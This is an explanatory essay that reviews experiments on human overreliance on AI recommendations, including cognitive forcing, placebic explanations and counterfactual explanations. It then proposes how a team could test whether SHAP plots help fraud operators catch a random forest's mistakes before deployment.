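In *Trust the Explanation or my Expectation?*, Hunsicker, Duhl and colleagues (2026) asked 218 people to rate six job applicants using CVs and a system's suitability scores, three of which were 40% too low. Participants who saw explanations stayed closer to the inaccurate scores than those who didn't, although the researchers had expected explanations to help people notice bad advice. With accurate scores, the explanations made little difference. Participants could check the scores against the CVs, so being able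 to check a score doesn't guarantee that people will do it well.

### Checking has to be worth the effort

An operator has a reason to check a prediction when

$$q \times d \times L > c$$

where $q$ is the chance that the model is wrong, $d$ is the chance that the check would reveal this, $L$ is the cost of a mistake and $c$ is the cost of checking. If a forest is wrong in 5% of cases, a check catches half of its mistakes and each mistake costs $200, a check is worth $5. Halving the forest's error rate halves that value. An analyst under pressure to close cases may also put a lower value on $L$ than her employer does.

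People seem to weigh effort against reward in roughly this way. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2022) reports five experiments in which a total of 731 people had to find which of four exits led out of a maze. A simulated model recommended an exit and was right 80% of the time. Some participants also saw the model's path to that exit highlighted, and when the model was wrong, the path went through a wall.

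In small and medium mazes, the highlighted path made no clear difference to how often people accepted a wrong exit. In the largest mazes (50 rows by 50 columns), it reduced overreliance and raised accuracy. Solving a maze that large alone takes a lot of work, so checking the path saves much more effort than in a small one.

Making the explanation harder to use removed the benefit. When the model gave its path in words ("left, up, right"), people accepted wrong exits about as often as they did with no explanation. When the path turned blue after crossing a wall, which made the mistake more obvious, nobody accepted a wrong exit, although only 15 people saw this version. People also accepted fewer wrong exits when each correct answer earned them 50 cents instead of one cent.

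These results show that explanations can improve reliance, but the results don't carry over easily to SHAP. Every wrong path in the maze contained a visible error, whereas a SHAP plot has no comparable sign that a prediction is wrong. A fraud analyst who reads that a new delivery address added 12 points must still find out whether the customer has moved, though the plot may save her time by directing her to the right record.

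*Assessing the communication gap between AI models and healthcare professionals* reports that explanations made users reflect for longer when they disagreed with the model. The extra time doesn't prove that they checked more carefully, because they may have just needed it to reconcile the model's prediction with their own judgment.

### An explanation can persuade by being there

In an experiment by the psychologist Ellen Langer and others, a researcher asked people at a library photocopier to let her go first. When she had only a few pages to copy, 60% agreed if she gave no reason, and 94% agreed if she said she was in a rush. If she said it was "because I have to make copies", which gave them no real reason, 93% agreed.

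Eiband, Buschek and colleagues (2019), in *The Impact of Placebic Explanations on Trust in Intelligent Systems*, tried something similar with a mock diet app. Thirty people used it to plan meals for a mother who dislikes salad, and the app recommended a salad for lunch. Ten people got no explanations, ten got real ones and ten got empty ones, such as the claim that the recommendation was best "since it was calculated by the algorithm". Trust ratings were similar with real and empty explanations, and mostly higher than with none.

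Four people in each of the groups given explanations chose the salad, while nobody in the group without explanations did. With only ten people per group, a difference this large between two groups would arise by chance about 9% of the time. The result is suggestive at best, but it covers what people chose as well as what they said.

A larger and more worrying experiment used accurate but irrelevant information. In *"Trust Junk" Leads to Unjustified Support for Highly Discriminatory Predictive Models*, Correll, Havens and Nourani (2026) built a model that predicts whether law graduates will pass the bar exam. It predicts that every Black man will fail and that everyone else will pass. It is right 93.7% of the time, but predicting a pass for everyone would be right 94.8% of the time.

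Eighty-three people judged eight candidates while able to see the model's predictions. The first group saw each candidate's profile and a note on where the model came from. The second also saw statistics on the model's accuracy. The third saw all of this plus charts of the candidate's scores and profiles of similar candidates. None of this showed which features the model used.

The third group agreed with the model 82.6% of the time, compared with 69.5% for the other two groups. When the model was wrong, they followed it 89.3% of the time, compared with 75.3%. Their average trust rating was 25.3 points, compared with 16.8 in the first group. Twelve of the 28 people in the first group raised concerns about race or gender, more than in either of the other groups, but nobody worked out the rule completely.

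The third group saw more of everything, so the experiment can't show which part was persuasive. It also isn't evidence against SHAP values themselves, because interventional SHAP would have attributed the predictions entirely to race and gender, revealing what the other charts hid. But software often surrounds SHAP plots with accuracy figures, histograms and similar cases, which could have the same effect.

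The content of an explanation still affects trust. In *How do I fool you?* (2019), misleading explanations led domain experts to trust a model that experts distrusted when they could see how it worked. Their trust depended mainly on whether race and gender appeared in the explanation. In *The Effects of Meaningful and Meaningless Explanations on Trust*, however, Nourani, Kabir and colleagues (2019) found that people underestimated an image classifier's accuracy when its explanations made little sense to them. An operator might likewise reject a correct prediction because the forest relied on an unfamiliar feature.

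### Asking for a judgement first

One remedy is to make people think before they see the advice, or before they can act on it. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested this by showing 199 people photographs of meals and asking them to pick the ingredient highest in carbohydrates and choose a replacement. A simulated model was right about the ingredient 75% of the time, and its explanations gave the carbohydrate savings and flavour similarity of each suggested replacement.

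Some participants saw the advice and explanation immediately. Others used one of three "cognitive forcing" designs, in which they had to make their own choice first, wait 30 seconds, or click a button before seeing the advice. The results below concern participants' choice of ingredient.

| | No advice | Advice shown immediately | Cognitive forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, all cases | 42% | 56% | 57% |
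| Correct when the advice was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the advice when it was wrong | | 64% | 48% |

Forcing clearly reduced overreliance, but people still did much worse with wrong advice than with none. It also didn't raise overall accuracy. Judging from the averages, accuracy with correct advice fell from about 72% to 67%, which cancelled most of the gain. Had the model been wrong in only 10% of cases, the same rates would have given 63% accuracy with forcing and 66% without it. Whether forcing is worthwhile therefore depends on how often the model is wrong and how much harm each kind of mistake does.

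The three forcing designs didn't differ significantly from one another, so the experiment doesn't show that asking for a first judgement works better than imposing a delay. When the advice was wrong, people tended to do worse with the designs they preferred and trusted more. A team that chooses its interface by asking operators which they like could easily pick the one that leads to the most overreliance.

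Raees and Papangelis list cognitive forcing among the methods that improved appropriate reliance in their review, but it doesn't always work. *AI Watchdog (2026)* reports a study of 373 people in which three forcing methods failed to reduce the bias that AI recommendations introduced into psychiatric assessments of violence risk. PSNet's *A cognitive forcing tool to mitigate cognitive bias* (2019) summarizes a randomized trial without AI in which physicians believed an exercise against biased thinking had helped them, but their diagnoses were no more accurate.

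### Confidence, counterfactuals and opposing arguments

An operator can use a calibrated confidence score to judge how often to expect mistakes. If a forest's scores are calibrated, about 80% of the payments it scores at 80% are fraudulent. In the experiment by Bansal and colleagues, people who saw a recommendation with calibrated confidence outperformed both the model and people working alone. But nobody saw the recommendation without the confidence, so it isn't clear how much the confidence contributed.

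However, Buçinca and colleagues found that adding a warning about the model's uncertainty to its explanation made no significant difference, and the review by Raees and Papangelis lists uncertainty displays as having no effect on appropriate reliance. A confidence score also doesn't reveal the mistakes a model makes with high confidence. Still, a team should calibrate the score before adding anything else to the screen, since operators will see it anyway.

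*Improving Understanding and Trust in AI* (Röber, Goedhart and colleagues, 2026) compared two kinds of counterfactual explanation in a study of 236 people estimating house prices. A point counterfactual gives one set of values that would change the model's output, such as a floor area of 120 square metres. An interval counterfactual gives a range for each feature, such as 110 to 135 square metres. Other participants saw feature importance scores or no explanation.

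Only the people with interval counterfactuals estimated prices significantly better than those with no explanation. Later, when participants could either set the price themselves or let the model do it, this was also the only group that chose the model significantly more often. The difference disappeared when the researchers hid three of the ten features, and every group then chose the model more than half the time.

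The differences between the kinds of explanation weren't statistically significant, although Röber and colleagues call interval explanations superior. They also use reliance as a measure of trust, which leaves open whether the extra reliance was appropriate. People generally made larger errors when they set the price themselves, so greater reliance on the model probably helped on average. But the experiment doesn't show that they relied on the model for the houses it priced well and overruled it for the others.

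Another idea is to present the case against the recommendation as well as the case for it. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations (2026)* reports that two-sided explanations from language models led to the best performance and the least trust in wrong answers. However, Bansal and colleagues found that highlighting evidence for both answers made people less likely to agree with the model when its confidence was low, but didn't significantly improve their accuracy.

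A language model's argument about the answer itself may contain a step that the reader can check, but the red and blue bars of a SHAP plot aren't arguments of this kind.

### Training operators or simplifying the model

Many data scientists in the study by Kaur and colleagues misread a plot's axis, and training could stop operators from making that mistake. Training is less likely to help them spot wrong predictions, because a person can read every bar correctly and still not know whether the score is right. Buçinca and colleagues cite clinical studies in which interventions at the moment of decision improved diagnosis more than teaching people about their biases did.

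Operators may benefit more from training on past cases, including the forest's mistakes, and being told the right answer after each one. This would let them learn where the forest tends to fail, as people may have done with the book reviews, and should help them rely on it more selectively. These experiments didn't test this training separately.

A more radical response is to replace the forest with a model people can read directly, such as a short list of rules. The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argued in 2019 that high-stakes decisions call for such models. If an explanation of an opaque model may be inaccurate, an operator has to decide whether to trust the explanation as well as the prediction.

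Fok and Weld argue that studies have not shown people to make significantly better decisions with a readable model than with an opaque model that comes with explanations. They think this is because both show how the model reached its answer, not whether the answer is right. For example, the weights of a large linear model explain its predictions with perfect accuracy but are nearly useless for checking whether a prediction is right. In one experiment on house prices that Bansal and colleagues list, people who saw a regression model's predictions and its most important features were wrong by $232,000 on average. The model alone was wrong by $200,000 and people alone by $331,000.

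Rudin's argument is stronger for auditing than for individual decisions. The bar exam model is a one-line rule, and anyone who read it would see at once that it discriminates. To see how much accuracy a simpler model would lose, a developer can fit a shallow tree or a generalized additive model to the same data and compare its errors with the forest's. If the difference is small, the simpler model is probably the better choice, even if operators are no better at judging when to rely on it.

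### A test before deployment

Neither these remedies nor SHAP values are reliable enough to adopt without testing. A team can test them with its own operators on past cases with known outcomes, without affecting customers or patients. The cases should resemble normal work and must not come from the forest's training data.

The test needs at least three conditions:

- The forest's score alone, with no explanation.
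- The score with the SHAP plot that the team plans to use.
- The score with an empty explanation, such as a list of the same features in a fixed order with no attributions.

The third is based on a suggestion by Eiband and colleagues. If the empty explanation changes decisions as much as the SHAP plot does, the attributions probably did not cause the change.

Each operator should work in all three conditions, in random order and with different cases in each. Every case should also appear in every condition, for different operators. Otherwise the effect of practice, or of an easy batch of cases, could be mistaken for an effect of SHAP.

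To calculate both reliance rates, the team needs each operator's judgement before and after seeing the score and any explanation. However, asking operators to judge first is itself a form of cognitive forcing. If they will see the score immediately in their normal work, the team should also show it immediately in a second set of cases and compare how often operators accept wrong scores in each set.

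The forest's mistakes are the most informative cases, but a random sample contains few of them. In the earlier example of 100 payments, the reviewer started out right in 15 of the 20 cases the model got wrong. If the team adds known mistakes until they make up 40 of every 100 cases, the reviewer will start out right in about 30 of those 40, and 270 reviews per condition will provide as much information about self-reliance as 540 did before. However, operators may notice the extra mistakes and become more suspicious than usual. The team should therefore use the same mix in every condition and recalculate overall accuracy for the forest's normal error rate.

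The mistakes added to the test should be ones the forest actually made. If someone changes a score by hand, the SHAP values no longer add up to it, and an operator could spot the mistake from that mismatch alone. To test whether SHAP helps operators find bad data, the team can put an error into the record, such as a misplaced decimal point, and rerun the forest and the explainer on it.

Operators in a test also need a reason to care whether their answers are right. In the maze experiments, a bonus changed how often people accepted wrong exits. In one experiment in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know" (2026)*, money made people more accurate only when they had AI advice. A test without stakes may therefore overstate how much operators would overrely on AI at work. A test can address this by paying for correct decisions or, better, by weighting the bonus by how serious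 each mistake would be.

The team should report final accuracy, the consequences of mistakes and the time per case alongside the two reliance rates. Fok and Weld illustrate why the rates aren't enough with two people who can always tell whether a model is right. The model is right 10% of the time, and the two people are right 80% and 50% of the time on their own. Both rely on the model perfectly, but their final accuracy is 82% and 55%. A trust questionnaire is also worth including, mainly to see whether trust rises when self-reliance falls.

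Before the test starts, the team should decide how large a fall in self-reliance it would accept, because a result that isn't statistically significant doesn't show that SHAP is harmless. Suppose self-reliance is about 40% and each condition has 80 cases in which the operator starts out right and the forest is wrong. The margin of error for the difference between two conditions is 15 percentage points. Reducing it to 5 takes about 740 such cases per condition, or roughly 2,500 reviews even with the extra mistakes. The test will need more if operators differ a lot from one another. A team that can't collect enough reviews will have to accept a wider margin or show the SHAP plots only to its developers.
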